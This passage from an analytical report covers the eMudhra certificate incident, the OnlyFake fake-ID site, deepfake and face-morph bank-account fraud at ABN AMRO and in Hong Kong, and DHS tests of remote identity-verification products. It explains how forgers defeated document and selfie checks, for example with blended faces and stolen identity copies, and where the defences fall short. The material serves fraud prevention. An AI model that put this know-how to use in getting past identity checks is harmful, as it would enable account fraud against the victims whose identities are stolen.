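- If it can do neither, they should consider removing the roots that vouch for the intermediates.

Removing a root is much cruder, because it also invalidates the genuine certificates beneath it. Mozilla still removed one on 20 October from the list it shares with other software, and warned that some servers would become unreachable for non-Firefox users until those servers changed certificates. Apple began blocking the same root on 23 October, and by 27 October Chrome was removing an eMudhra root too, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026). Mozilla received reports that two Indian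 government sites would not load, and filed both under the eMudhra incident. The Dutch government had feared similar disruption on a larger scale in 2011.

Most major Linux distributions and programming languages had released corrected lists by the time the disclosure website was updated, but each correction still had to reach the machines that needed it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go programming language, expected a bigger clean-up than the one for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. He was thinking of smart devices, forgotten servers and abandoned programs that carry their own copies of the roots. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security firm Sonatype, told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where such lists are. Dutch officials had likewise discovered that they did not know where they used DigiNotar's certificates.

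### The company leaves the business

On 22 October eMudhra announced it would withdraw from the global market for website certificates. Srinivasan said the business brought in only about 1% of revenue and compliance requirements had made it costly to run. He blamed social media for amplifying the incident. India's technology ministry said it was investigating, but accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering".

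eMudhra can give up its website certificate business and keep nearly all its income, unlike DigiNotar, which went bankrupt when browsers stopped trusting it. eMudhra promised a full report on the cause and said it would keep its revocation services running until every certificate had expired or been replaced. Google was investigating whether Chrome should keep trusting eMudhra's remaining authorities.

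### Whether AI was involved

No source reports that AI played any part in the hijacks, in eMudhra's mistake or in Wayne's discovery of it. That doesn't rule it out, since attackers and researchers don't always disclose their tools. But neither failure depended on convincing fakes. The hijackers passed a real test of domain control, and the eMudhra flaw went undiscovered for 18 months because nobody checked the keys properly. If AI makes such checks easy, it will help whichever side runs them first, attackers or defenders.

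### Would stricter rules have helped?

Neither failure would have been stopped by the rule that certificate authorities must now repeat their domain checks from several network locations, which guards against an attacker misdirecting traffic near one of them. Once the authoritative records for .gh, .sl and .as had been changed, an authority looking up the domain from anywhere in the world would have found the attackers' answer. A forger with one of eMudhra's keys would have skipped the domain check.

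Shorter certificate lifetimes would have helped somewhat with the hijacks, though they would not have prevented an attacker from reading a victim's email on the first afternoon. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in stages. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and is due to fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Expiry matters most for software that ignores revocation, because such software will accept a false certificate until it expires. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, so this software could have accepted the ones for .gh names until about 21 December. A 47-day limit would have brought that date forward to early November.

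Those limits would not have contained the eMudhra failure, because a forger who holds an authority's key can sign a new certificate whenever the old one expires. The lifetime of the intermediate certificate matters instead. eMudhra's intermediates were due to last until April 2040, and outdated software that ignores revocation may keep trusting them until then unless someone updates it.

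## OnlyFake: identity documents generated by computer

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences, for about $15 each, to people who wanted to pass online identity checks under a false name. No government had issued the documents, and no physical copies existed. Unlike the forgers in the certificate cases, OnlyFake's customers didn't need an issuer's keys, systems or records.

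OnlyFake became known as an AI forgery service. Its Ukrainian founder, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in a New York court in February 2026, and information that has emerged since suggests that the site relied on AI less than his advertising implied.

### From hand editing to a web form

Nazarenko told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he began by altering passport scans by hand in his grandfather's apartment. A single high-quality fake could take him a week. He sped up the work with templates, then built a website that automatically filled them in with the details customers typed. He added generative AI only after that.

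The templates came from real documents. Nazarenko offered money over the messaging app Telegram for good scans of identity documents, especially American ones, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interview.

*Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025) traces the business through old forum posts and archived web pages. Indra did the research for Resistant AI, a company that sells software for detecting forged documents. OnlyFake was selling templates under another name by 2021, and someone registered the onlyfake.org address in February 2022. The version launched in 2023 could produce a batch of documents from a spreadsheet.

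Indra found very little evidence that AI created the documents themselves. It seemed to supply only the portraits and signatures. According to Antipov's summary, AI supplied the faces and backgrounds. In both accounts, the document came from a template. Underhill (2026), in *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty*, called the site AI-powered, as did much of the press, but prosecutors didn't mention AI in their announcement of the guilty plea.

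The generated faces may still have mattered, because someone opening hundreds of accounts needs hundreds of portraits. A bank that compares new applicants with old ones could notice the same face, or the same carpet in the background of the photos.

Indra also thought generative AI could not yet produce a complete document, because its results varied too much between attempts. Image models have improved since then, so this may no longer be true. If a general-purpose model can draw a whole licence correctly, a forger doesn't need a collection of templates or a site like OnlyFake, and any safeguards set by the model's maker matter more.

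### What the fakes got past

The first report on OnlyFake was 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* (February 2024). The reporter, Joseph Cox, had the site make an image of a California driving licence that appeared to be lying on a carpet. He used a second fake to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024), the second fake was a British passport, and OnlyFake also falsified the hidden data in its image files so that they seemed to come from a phone in a particular place. Former OKX employees later said that the exchange had tightened its checks after the test.

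One success at one exchange shows that the fakes could work, but it isn't enough to estimate a false accept rate. Indra found that OnlyFake's operators regularly posted screenshots of accounts they said their fakes had opened elsewhere, but these were advertisements, and the operators had no reason to post failures. The prosecutors' announcement describes the fakes as a way around banks' and exchanges' identity checks, but it doesn't name any bank or exchange that accepted one or give the number of accounts opened.

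In February 2024 a group of UN experts wrote to OnlyFake that North Korean IT workers had used its documents to register with freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services, so they could get jobs under other names. Antipov reports that Nazarenko refused to give the experts the information they wanted.

Face matching and liveness detection don't help much against OnlyFake's documents. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that customers could upload a photo of their choice. A customer who uploaded his own would pass both checks, because he would be a live person whose face matched the fake passport, and the bank would open an account for someone who doesn't exist. A customer who also wanted to hide his face would need more than the fake document, and the owner had told 404 Media that he planned to add a selfie generator.

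### How much OnlyFake sold

OnlyFake claimed that it could make up to 20,000 documents a day. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, has the best official figures. Customers generated at least about 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, which would have taken half a day at the advertised rate. The site offered driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries, and customers could buy up to 1,000 fakes at a time.

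The true total is probably well above 10,000. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site. That equals 80,000 documents at $15 each, or more if many customers got the bulk discount. Some of the money may have come from other sales, such as templates.

People were selling fakes on this scale before generative AI. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged two men with running SecondEye, a Karachi business that, from at least 2011, allegedly sold digital fakes for opening online accounts. The IRS's *Indy man sentenced to 3 years probation* describes an Indianapolis man who made more than 30,000 physical fake licences and other cards in four years and mailed them to customers.

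OnlyFake made forgery quick and easy for buyers, who chose a document from a menu and had the picture in under a minute. Unskilled people could therefore make many good fakes. Most of this speed and ease came from ordinary automation. Nothing published shows that the pictures were better than those a skilled forger could already make by hand.

### The arrest and what followed

The site went offline soon after the first report, 404 Media noted. Nazarenko expected to be arrested immediately and destroyed his laptop. But OnlyFake was selling again by May 2024, when the FBI began making undercover purchases. Over two months, agents bought a fake US passport, passport card, Social Security card, New York driving licence and New York state identity card. Although the site's terms allowed customers to use its products only "as a joke for friends", a customer service employee advised one agent on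 how to get the fakes past cryptocurrency exchanges.

Nazarenko had cashed out his earnings through an exchange account in his own name, which would have made him easier to identify. Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In June 2026 the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Immigration authorities held him for two more months and deported him in August.

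The prosecution stopped one seller. Indra had already found other template sellers with larger collections or more visitors than OnlyFake, and Antipov reports that imitators have kept the market going.

### What a photograph leaves out

A photograph loses or flattens most of the features that officials check in person.

| Security feature | How an official tests it | What one ordinary photo shows |
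|---|---|---|
| Hologram or colour-changing ink | Tilts the document and watches the change | The pattern from a single angle |
| Raised or engraved print | Feels it | Some shading at most |
| Ultraviolet ink | Puts it under an ultraviolet lamp | Nothing |
| Microprint | Looks through a magnifier | Often just a thin line |
| Chip | Reads it and checks the issuer's signature | None of the data on it |

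A forger making a physical card has to find a material that changes as the card tilts, whereas OnlyFake only had to draw how a hologram looks at one moment. Asking the applicant to tilt the card on video only partly restores the hologram as a test of authenticity.

Software can check whether the fonts and layout are right, and whether the printed details match the barcode or the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport. These checks catch careless forgers. But OnlyFake's operators offered free tools that generated matching barcodes and machine-readable lines, so a forged document can have matching details too.

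*Document Authenticity Verification Requirements*, published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, describes how laboratories should test such software. It grades documents in five tiers by their security features and excludes the bottom two, because those documents have too few features for software to detect fraud reliably through a phone. Documents in the top tier have a chip with signed data. US driving licences don't reach that tier, so a bank can't ask an American applicant to scan a licence's chip with a phone, as it could with a passport.

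The FIDO Alliance also cautions that a security feature does no good if the software doesn't check it, and that some features don't show up in visible light. Its tests don't cover whether the applicant has the original document. An unaltered scan of a genuine licence counts as genuine, even if a thief stole it from somebody's email.

### Asking the issuer instead

A bank can ask the agency that issued a licence whether the details are right, rather than relying on the picture alone. In the United States, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) runs the Driver's License Data Verification service, which connects businesses and government bodies to the state licensing agencies for this check.

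The bank submits details from the licence, such as the licence number, name, address, issue and expiry dates, height and eye colour. The service compares each one with the issuing state's records and returns "true" or "false". AAMVA's *DLDV Overview for Customers* says the service never sends back the state's data, so a bank that submits the wrong address learns only that it is wrong. AAMVA must approve every customer, according to its page on the *Driver's License Data Verification (DLDV) Service*.

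The service doesn't examine the card, the photo or the signature, so its result doesn't depend on how good a forgery looks. This is both a strength and a weakness. Suppose Carla has a genuine licence from a participating state, and a bank submits every field.

| What the bank receives | What the records check returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person with a made-up licence number | No matching licence | Forgery caught |
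| Carla's expired licence with a new expiry date | "False" for the expiry date | Alteration caught |
| Carla's real details with a thief's photo | "True" for everything | Forgery missed |
| A genuine licence that a thief obtained in Carla's name | "True" for everything | Fraud missed |
| Carla's own licence after she has moved house | Possibly "false" for the address | Honest applicant flagged |

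The first row covers the simplest use of OnlyFake, in which the customer makes up a name and number. Even if the number belonged to someone, the name wouldn't match. A better image model wouldn't help the customer, because the bank is no longer relying on the image.

The thief in the third row can get past the check by using a real person's details, which criminals already trade. *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, describes a man who sold stolen American identities to North Korean IT workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that a man's online storage contained a fake New York licence with a real resident's name and details. If those details were complete and current, a records check would have confirmed them. The bank would need other evidence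 that the applicant was the person in the records, such as a match with the photo the state holds, but this service doesn't compare photos.

In the fourth row, the issuer's record itself is wrong. The thief may have applied with Carla's birth certificate, and the licensing agency then put his photo on a genuine card. The U.S. Department of Justice has prosecuted a man who sold real people's documents, which some buyers could use to apply for more documents in the same names. If a bank checks such a card with the issuer, the issuer will confirm it because it matches the incorrect record. Certificate authorities were misled in much the same way when they consulted the hijacked domain records.

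### Honest people who don't match

The last row describes a common problem. Ping Identity builds the service into its own product, and its guide, *PingOne Verify and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrator’s system*, gives several reasons why a genuine licence may fail. Many states don't require a new card after a move, and some extend a licence in their records without printing a new one. Even "St." in place of "Street" can sometimes cause a mismatch.

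The bank therefore has to decide which mismatches to tolerate. If it requires the address to match, it will turn away people who have moved, but if it ignores the address, a thief can put his own on a copy of Carla's licence and have the bank's letters sent there. Ping Identity says the check flags potential fraud in 0.5% of documents that had already passed other checks, but doesn't say how many of those turn out to be forgeries and how many belong to people like Carla.

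Coverage is incomplete too. Ping Identity says the service covers 44 jurisdictions with about 73% of the US population, and thinks nationwide coverage is unlikely. The figure may be slightly old, since IDScan.net's *DMV data verification checks add two states* (2024) gave the same figure before Pennsylvania joined, and Ping Identity's guide already includes instructions for Pennsylvania. AAMVA (2026) reports strong growth in the service. However, it would not have caught the fake that passed at OKX, because that was a British passport.

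Some agencies combine the records check with a look at the card. Under the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration's *Updated MDID Request Process* (2024), a car dealer registering ownership for a customer with an out-of-state licence can send the agency a report from the service instead of a copy of the licence, but must still check the licence at the point of sale. A bank that deals with customers only online can't examine the physical card.

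States are also starting to digitally sign the data in the licence's barcode, so a bank can detect changes without asking the issuer. California DMV's *Digital Signature* describes one design, and in October 2026 AAMVA added signatures to its standard for licence barcodes. A forger can't sign an invented person's details without the state's private key, but he could still copy Carla's signed barcode onto a picture of a licence with his own face.

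## ABN AMRO: 46 bank accounts opened with altered selfies

A Dutchman used altered selfies to open 46 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. Prosecutors gave that count in March 2026, though reports of the verdict in June gave 47. A thief with a copy of someone else's passport usually looks nothing like its photo. He can put his own face on the copy, as an OnlyFake customer could, or alter the selfie he sends with it.

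### Where the identity documents came from

Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* reports that some of the documents came from social media and others from people looking for a home. An advertisement on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, offered a flat in Amsterdam for rent, and people who enquired were told to send a copy of their identity document for verification. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a case study by Brightside, which sells anti-fraud training, adds that the flat didn't exist, that would-be tenants also sent pay slips, and that more documents came from older data breaches.

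Landlords often ask for identification, so the request would not have seemed odd. Many people also keep copies online, where a hacker could find them. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 people, ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking*, 47% of young adults and 35% of people aged 35 and over said they stored a copy of their identity document online, for instance in their email.

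A copy was enough because the bank's app accepted a photograph of a document. If the bank had required the app to read the document's chip, it would have rejected anyone who had only a copy.

### Why one image can match two people

The app asked for a photo of the identity document and a selfie, and software compared the two faces. Patishman (2026) argues in *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* that companies worry too much about wholly artificial faces. In this fraud, as in many others, the documents and the people were real, and the man altered the pictures just enough to pass the check.

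Face-matching software turns each face into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It accepts two pictures as a match if their lists are close enough. Suppose the software used only one number per face, and the bank accepted any two pictures within 6 points of each other. If Anna's passport photo scored 20 and a thief's selfie scored 30, the selfie would fail because it is 10 points from her photo. A blend of the two faces might score 25, which is 5 points from each, so the software would match it to either person.

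The bank could lower the limit to 4 points, but then it might refuse Anna herself if she has aged since her passport photo. The thief could also respond by making the blend look more like Anna. A vendor's published false accept rate doesn't show how well its software would detect blended selfies, because such rates usually measure how often it accepts impostors who submit their own unaltered faces.

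The selfie only has to match Anna's document to open the account, but keeping some of the thief's features in it could help him later. When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by phone in 2015, customers could also use a selfie to confirm their identity in the app afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. If a bank compares later selfies with the first one, a thief whose first selfie was a blend might pass with his own face. There is no report that the man did this, and his features may have remained only because he started from pictures of himself.

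### Did he alter the documents too?

Most reports describe altered selfies, but the charges also included forging documents. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that the bank's investigation had found an account opened with a false identity document. The man may therefore have altered some documents too, and the best defence depends on whether a thief alters the selfie or the photo on the document.

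| What the thief alters | Liveness detection | Reading the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The selfie | May catch it, but is weaker if he injects the image | Stops a thief who has only a copy, but not one who has the passport itself |
| The photo on the document | Finds nothing wrong, because he can take a real selfie | Exposes the change, because the chip holds the original photo |

It also isn't clear from public reporting how the selfies reached the bank, according to iProov (2026), which sells liveness detection. The man may have uploaded or injected them. Brightside calls the bank's check for a live person "thin". That is a reasonable guess, given how many accounts he opened, but Brightside cites nothing from the bank to support it.

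### How the bank noticed

The fraud came to light because one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. According to Brightside, the software missed the mismatch and a human reviewer spotted it. The bank investigated, found the other accounts and went to the police in May 2025. By then the man had been opening accounts for months, according to *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) on the Dutch news aggregator Drimble.

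A more careful forger would have avoided that mistake, so the bank was partly lucky. It might have noticed the fraud sooner if it had compared new applicants' selfies with one another, since dozens of them contained features of the same man. But in a bank with millions of customers, such a search would also flag innocent people who look alike.

The bank had another chance to catch the fraud when it mailed a debit card for each new account. Brightside reports that the man was carrying envelopes of cards and PINs, along with dozens of fake identity documents, when officers stopped him at a border crossing, so he must have had some way of collecting the cards. If the bank had sent them only to addresses it had confirmed independently, some victims would have received cards for accounts they had never opened.

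In 2015 the bank had also required new customers to pay one cent through iDEAL, a Dutch system for paying online from an existing bank account. An applicant therefore needed access to an account that another bank had already checked. The reports of the fraud don't mention this payment. ABN AMRO may have dropped the requirement by then, or the man may have found a way around it.

### The verdict and a second arrest

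The man told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. Brightside adds that security cameras had filmed him depositing large amounts of cash.

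His phone also showed that he had asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how someone might get around the checks. Brightside says he used other software to make the images. ChatGPT helped him with research he could have done with a search engine, and the chats left a record that the prosecution could use.

On 17 June 2026 Amsterdam District Court sentenced the 34-year-old to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). It also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is more than twice the €6,240 that prosecutors had requested in March.

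The award comes to less than €300 per account, but it covers only the bank's claim. Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to move money. Those victims' losses could be far larger than the award.

Police arrested a second man, a 38-year-old from Almere, on 28 October 2026. Prosecutors suspect him of defrauding a bank with deepfakes and forged identity documents, handling stolen personal data and laundering money, according to Drimble's *OM verdenkt man van oplichting bank met deepfakes* (2026). Omroep Flevoland doesn't name the bank, but it reports that a co-suspect received a sentence of two and a half years in June, which fits the ABN AMRO case. The second man has not been convicted. His arrest makes it more likely that the first man had help, but it doesn't show who made the images.

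### Face morphing in passport applications

A morph is a picture that combines two people's faces. Morphs are more dangerous in a passport than in a bank's app, because the passport office signs the picture and other organisations then rely on it for years.

Suppose a wanted man can't travel under his own name, and his friend Bram agrees to help. Bram applies for a passport with a photo that blends their faces. The examiner approves the application because the photo looks enough like Bram and his records are all genuine. The wanted man can then travel as Bram. At the border, the chip's signature is valid because the passport office issued the passport, and the photo looks enough like the wanted man. Checking with the passport office wouldn't help, since its records contain the same blended photo.

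The simplest defence is for the passport office to take the photo itself, so that the applicant has no chance to alter it. Offices that accept photos from applicants need some way to detect morphs. Guidance that NIST published in August 2025 compares two methods:

- Single-image detection examines only the submitted photo for traces of blending. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos, the best software caught up to 100% of morphs if its developers had trained it on examples from the same morphing program. On morphs from an unfamiliar program, detection could fall well below 40%.
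- Differential detection compares the submitted photo with a second one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate. It caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, depending on the program that had made them.

The second method is more dependable against new software, but a passport office can use it only if it has a trustworthy second photo. The office may not have one for a first-time applicant who sends everything by post or online.

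Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when morphs are rare. If a million applications included 100 morphs, a detector that catches 90% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos would flag 90 morphs and about 10,000 genuine photos. Staff would have to clear more than 100 honest applicants for each morph they found. They would also need a reliable way to tell morphs from genuine photos, such as asking the applicant to come in for a new photo.

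### The Hong Kong ring

Brightside describes a similar fraud in Hong Kong, where police arrested eight people in April 2025. The group had 21 stolen identity cards and made 44 bank account applications, about 30 of which succeeded. They merged their own faces with the cardholders' photos and used the accounts for money laundering and credit fraud. Brightside sells training against such frauds and reports these figures second-hand, so they are less certain than the Dutch ones.

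If the figures are right, about two-thirds of the applications succeeded, and the group used each card about twice on average. The Dutch reports don't say how many applications failed, so the two success rates can't be compared. Two-thirds also isn't a good estimate of how often such images fool banks in general, because police found this group and might never have noticed a less successful one. Some of the 14 or so failures may also have had nothing to do with the faces.

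The Dutchman worked at least partly from copies, but the Hong Kong group reportedly had stolen cards, so asking for the original card would not have stopped the group. When victims report a stolen card, banks have another defence if they can check a list of lost and stolen documents before opening an account.

Both cases fit the idea that AI lets people with little skill produce usable fakes. An MIT Technology Review investigation, cited by Brightside, found about two dozen Telegram channels selling stolen biometric data and ways to defeat identity checks. It is less clear that the fakes were better than older ones. People could blend two photographs by hand long before generative AI, and nobody has shown that a hand-edited selfie would have failed at ABN AMRO.

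### How common is this kind of fraud?

Official figures don't show how often accounts are opened with deepfakes. Politie, the Dutch police force, received almost 70,000 reports in 2023 across 11 major forms of online crime, nearly all of them fraud. It sorts these by type of scam, so an account opened with a deepfake could be recorded as helpdesk fraud. The police also declined to say whether online fraud was rising or falling overall, because some types had increased and others had decreased.

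In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister answered a question in parliament about criminals who copied people's faces to empty their bank accounts. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024) records his reply that the incident in question had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. His reply covered only that incident, which involved existing accounts rather than new ones. A year later ABN AMRO reported its own case to the police.

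Companies that sell identity checks publish much more dramatic numbers. Brightside cites vendors' estimates that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, and Entrust has reported a 165% rise in the deepfakes it detected. Brightside warns that such companies have a commercial reason to make the threat look large, and that their methods differ too much to compare their figures.

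Even a perfectly honest count of detected deepfakes would leave out the ones that succeeded. Suppose a vendor caught 400 deepfakes last year and 1,060 this year, a rise of 165%. Any of these explanations would produce the same headline:

| | Attempts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| This year, if the detector improved | 1,100 | 1,060 | 40 |
| This year, if criminals tried more often | 2,650 | 1,060 | 1,590 |
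| This year, if they tried more often with better fakes | 5,300 | 1,060 | 4,240 |

Successful fraud fell by more than 90% in the second row and rose sevenfold in the last. The vendor can't tell which row describes its situation, because it doesn't know how many fakes it missed. Its deepfake count would also rise if it gained customers or started labelling more kinds of altered image as deepfakes.

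ABN AMRO's experience shows how misleading a count of detected fakes can be. Until a reviewer noticed a man's face beside a woman's document, the bank had apparently detected none of the man's fakes, although dozens had succeeded. Court cases establish that particular frauds worked, but they include only criminals who were caught, so they give a minimum for the number of successful frauds.

A bank could get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of its existing accounts with stronger evidence, such as a chip reading or a visit to a branch. If it found 5 false identities among 10,000 accounts, it could estimate a rate of about 1 in 2,000, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be half or double that. Another approach is to test the checks with purpose-made fakes, as the US government has done. The testers know how many fakes they submitted, so they can count the ones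 that got through.

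## The US government's tests of remote identity checks, 2025–2026

The Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a test of commercial identity checks, at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025 and early 2026. The rally had a separate track for each part of a remote check: matching a selfie to the photo on an identity card, telling genuine cards from forgeries, and detecting whether a face belongs to a live person (liveness detection). Most products matched faces well, most judged documents badly, and results for liveness detection fell in between.

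For each kind of error, DHS set a threshold, which was the minimum acceptable performance, and a stricter goal for mature products.

### The 2023–2024 demonstration

DHS based the rally's benchmarks on the results of a similar earlier exercise, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally*.

The demonstration tested 12 document-checking products on 1,000 genuine state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS never published the detailed results, but it reported that performance depended on which state issued the card and which phone was used to photograph it, as Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains. DHS recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, and NIST has since included that figure in its identity standard.

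Face matching went better. Nine of 16 products wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users, although one failed to match anybody.

The liveness detection tests had 660 participants, and the testers carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. They tested passive products, which analyse an existing picture or video, and active products, which control the capture and often ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. The median active product accepted only 85% of genuine users. Active products wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. The median product let through 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but the worst let through 88%.

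### Matching a selfie to a card

Sixteen products entered the rally's face-matching track. The testers recruited 1,632 volunteers. Incode (2026), a participating company, says the recruitment took place in Maryland and California. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the testers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22.

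Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by another participant, lists what DHS required:

| Error | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to find a usable face in the selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Fails to find a usable face on the card | 5% | 1% |
| Rejects a genuine user | 5% | 1% |
| Accepts an impostor | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten of the 16 products met all the thresholds, and five of those also met all the goals. DHS judged the first three measures on each product's worst combination of phone and issuing state, so a product that worked on two phones and failed on the third would not pass. Some combinations had few attempts. Paravision's worst result for finding the face on a card was one failure in 298 attempts, so differences of a fraction of a percent between the leading products don't mean much.

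Some of the weaker products failed before comparing any faces because they couldn't crop the portrait from the photo of the card. Three products rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, thought poor configuration might explain some of the high rejection rates.

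Paravision's product made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons. In most of these, the "impostor" was another volunteer, who might have been a different sex from the cardholder or 40 years older. A thief with several stolen licences would pick one whose owner looked something like him, so the figures probably understate how often such a thief would succeed.

DHS therefore did a second analysis, using only pairs of similar age, sex and race. The median product's false match rate rose elevenfold. *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026) gives the counts for Shufti's product, one of the five that met all the main goals. The product made 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons overall, or about 1 in 54,000. Among similar pairs, it made 50 in about 250,000, or 1 in 5,000. Fayyaz describes the second result as within the rally's goal,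 but it is 0.02%, twice the 0.01% that Paravision gives as the goal for similar impostors.

Only three of the 16 products met that goal, and two of those three missed a different one. A product can keep out lookalikes by rejecting too many people overall, so a low false match rate is impressive only if genuine users also get through. Paravision's product met both goals.

Even the harder analysis used unaltered faces, so the published results don't include a rate for blended selfies like those at ABN AMRO. That rate could be far higher than 1 in 5,000.

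### Telling genuine cards from forgeries

Seven products entered the document track. The testers used genuine and counterfeit cards and smartphone images (Singal, *Inside DHS’s RIVR*, 2026). They got the forgeries through a laboratory at Homeland Security Investigations, the department's criminal investigation agency.

Only one of the seven products met the thresholds for both kinds of error. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine cards. The threshold for forgeries wasn't especially strict, since a product that accepted almost 5.7% of them met it.

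The companies behind two of the four products in the table have identified themselves, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their exact results. The other two products are anonymous.

| Product | Forgeries accepted | Genuine cards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink (number 6) | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode (number 5) | 13.79% | 0.6% |
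| Number 3 | Just under 5.7% | Above the threshold |
| Number 4 | More than 10% | More than 97% |

Product number 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine cards and more than 10% of forgeries, so a forgery was over three times as likely to pass as a genuine card. A bank would probably notice that it was turning away nearly every applicant, but it might respond by loosening the settings, which would let even more forgeries pass.

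Documents may be harder to check than faces partly because the training data is much harder to collect. Developers can train face-matching software on very large collections of faces, but document-checking software needs examples of each state's current and older cards, and preferably of circulating forgeries.

It isn't clear how many states' cards the testers used. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Fayyaz's figure of two issuing states is for the face-matching track, not the document track. Both accounts of the document track could be right if, for example, the genuine cards came from two states and the forgeries imitated many more, but neither company has confirmed this. If the genuine cards came from only two states, the false reject rates are a poor guide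 to how the products would treat applicants from the other 48.

### What the error rates mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, each with a picture of an identity card, and 1% of the cards are forged. That gives 1,000 forgeries and 99,000 genuine cards. If the products performed as they did in the rally, the bank would get these results:

| | Microblink | Incode |
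|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted | About 9 | About 138 |
| Genuine cards refused | About 3,119 | About 594 |
| Share of all refused cards that are genuine | 76% | 41% |

Microblink's product had the best overall result in the track, but three-quarters of the people the bank refuses when using it are honest. This is because genuine applicants far outnumber forgers, just as genuine passport applicants far outnumber those who submit morphs.

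Microblink's product stops 129 more forgeries than Incode's but turns away about 2,525 more genuine applicants, or about 20 for each extra forgery stopped. A company should prefer Microblink's product if accepting a forgery costs it more than about 20 times as much as refusing a genuine applicant. It probably does when the forgery would open a bank account for laundering money, but it may not when a website only needs to know whether someone is over 18.

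The answer also depends on how common forgeries are, which banks seldom know. If only 0.1% of the cards were forged, Microblink's product would turn away nearly 200 extra genuine applicants for each extra forgery it stopped.

The bank could give refused applicants a second check by asking for another document, checking the state's records or inviting them to a branch. If staff spent five minutes on each refused card, Microblink's product would create about 340 hours of work and Incode's about 120. The bank would want the second check to use different evidence, since a reviewer looking at the same photograph may make the same mistakes as the software.

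If a bank lets people try again without limit, the false accept rate for a single attempt understates the risk. If each attempt were independent, a forger who sent five different forgeries to Incode's product would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with about 4% for Microblink's. In practice, forgeries from the same source probably share the same faults, so repeated attempts would help less than these figures suggest. But cheap forgeries make it easier to try several kinds.

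### Detecting masks, photos and screens

Eighteen products entered the liveness track, six active and 12 passive. DHS said the attacks used photographs, displays, face masks and other techniques, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. The testers sorted the attacks into three classes, from Class A, the simplest, to Class C, which required special equipment and considerable resources.

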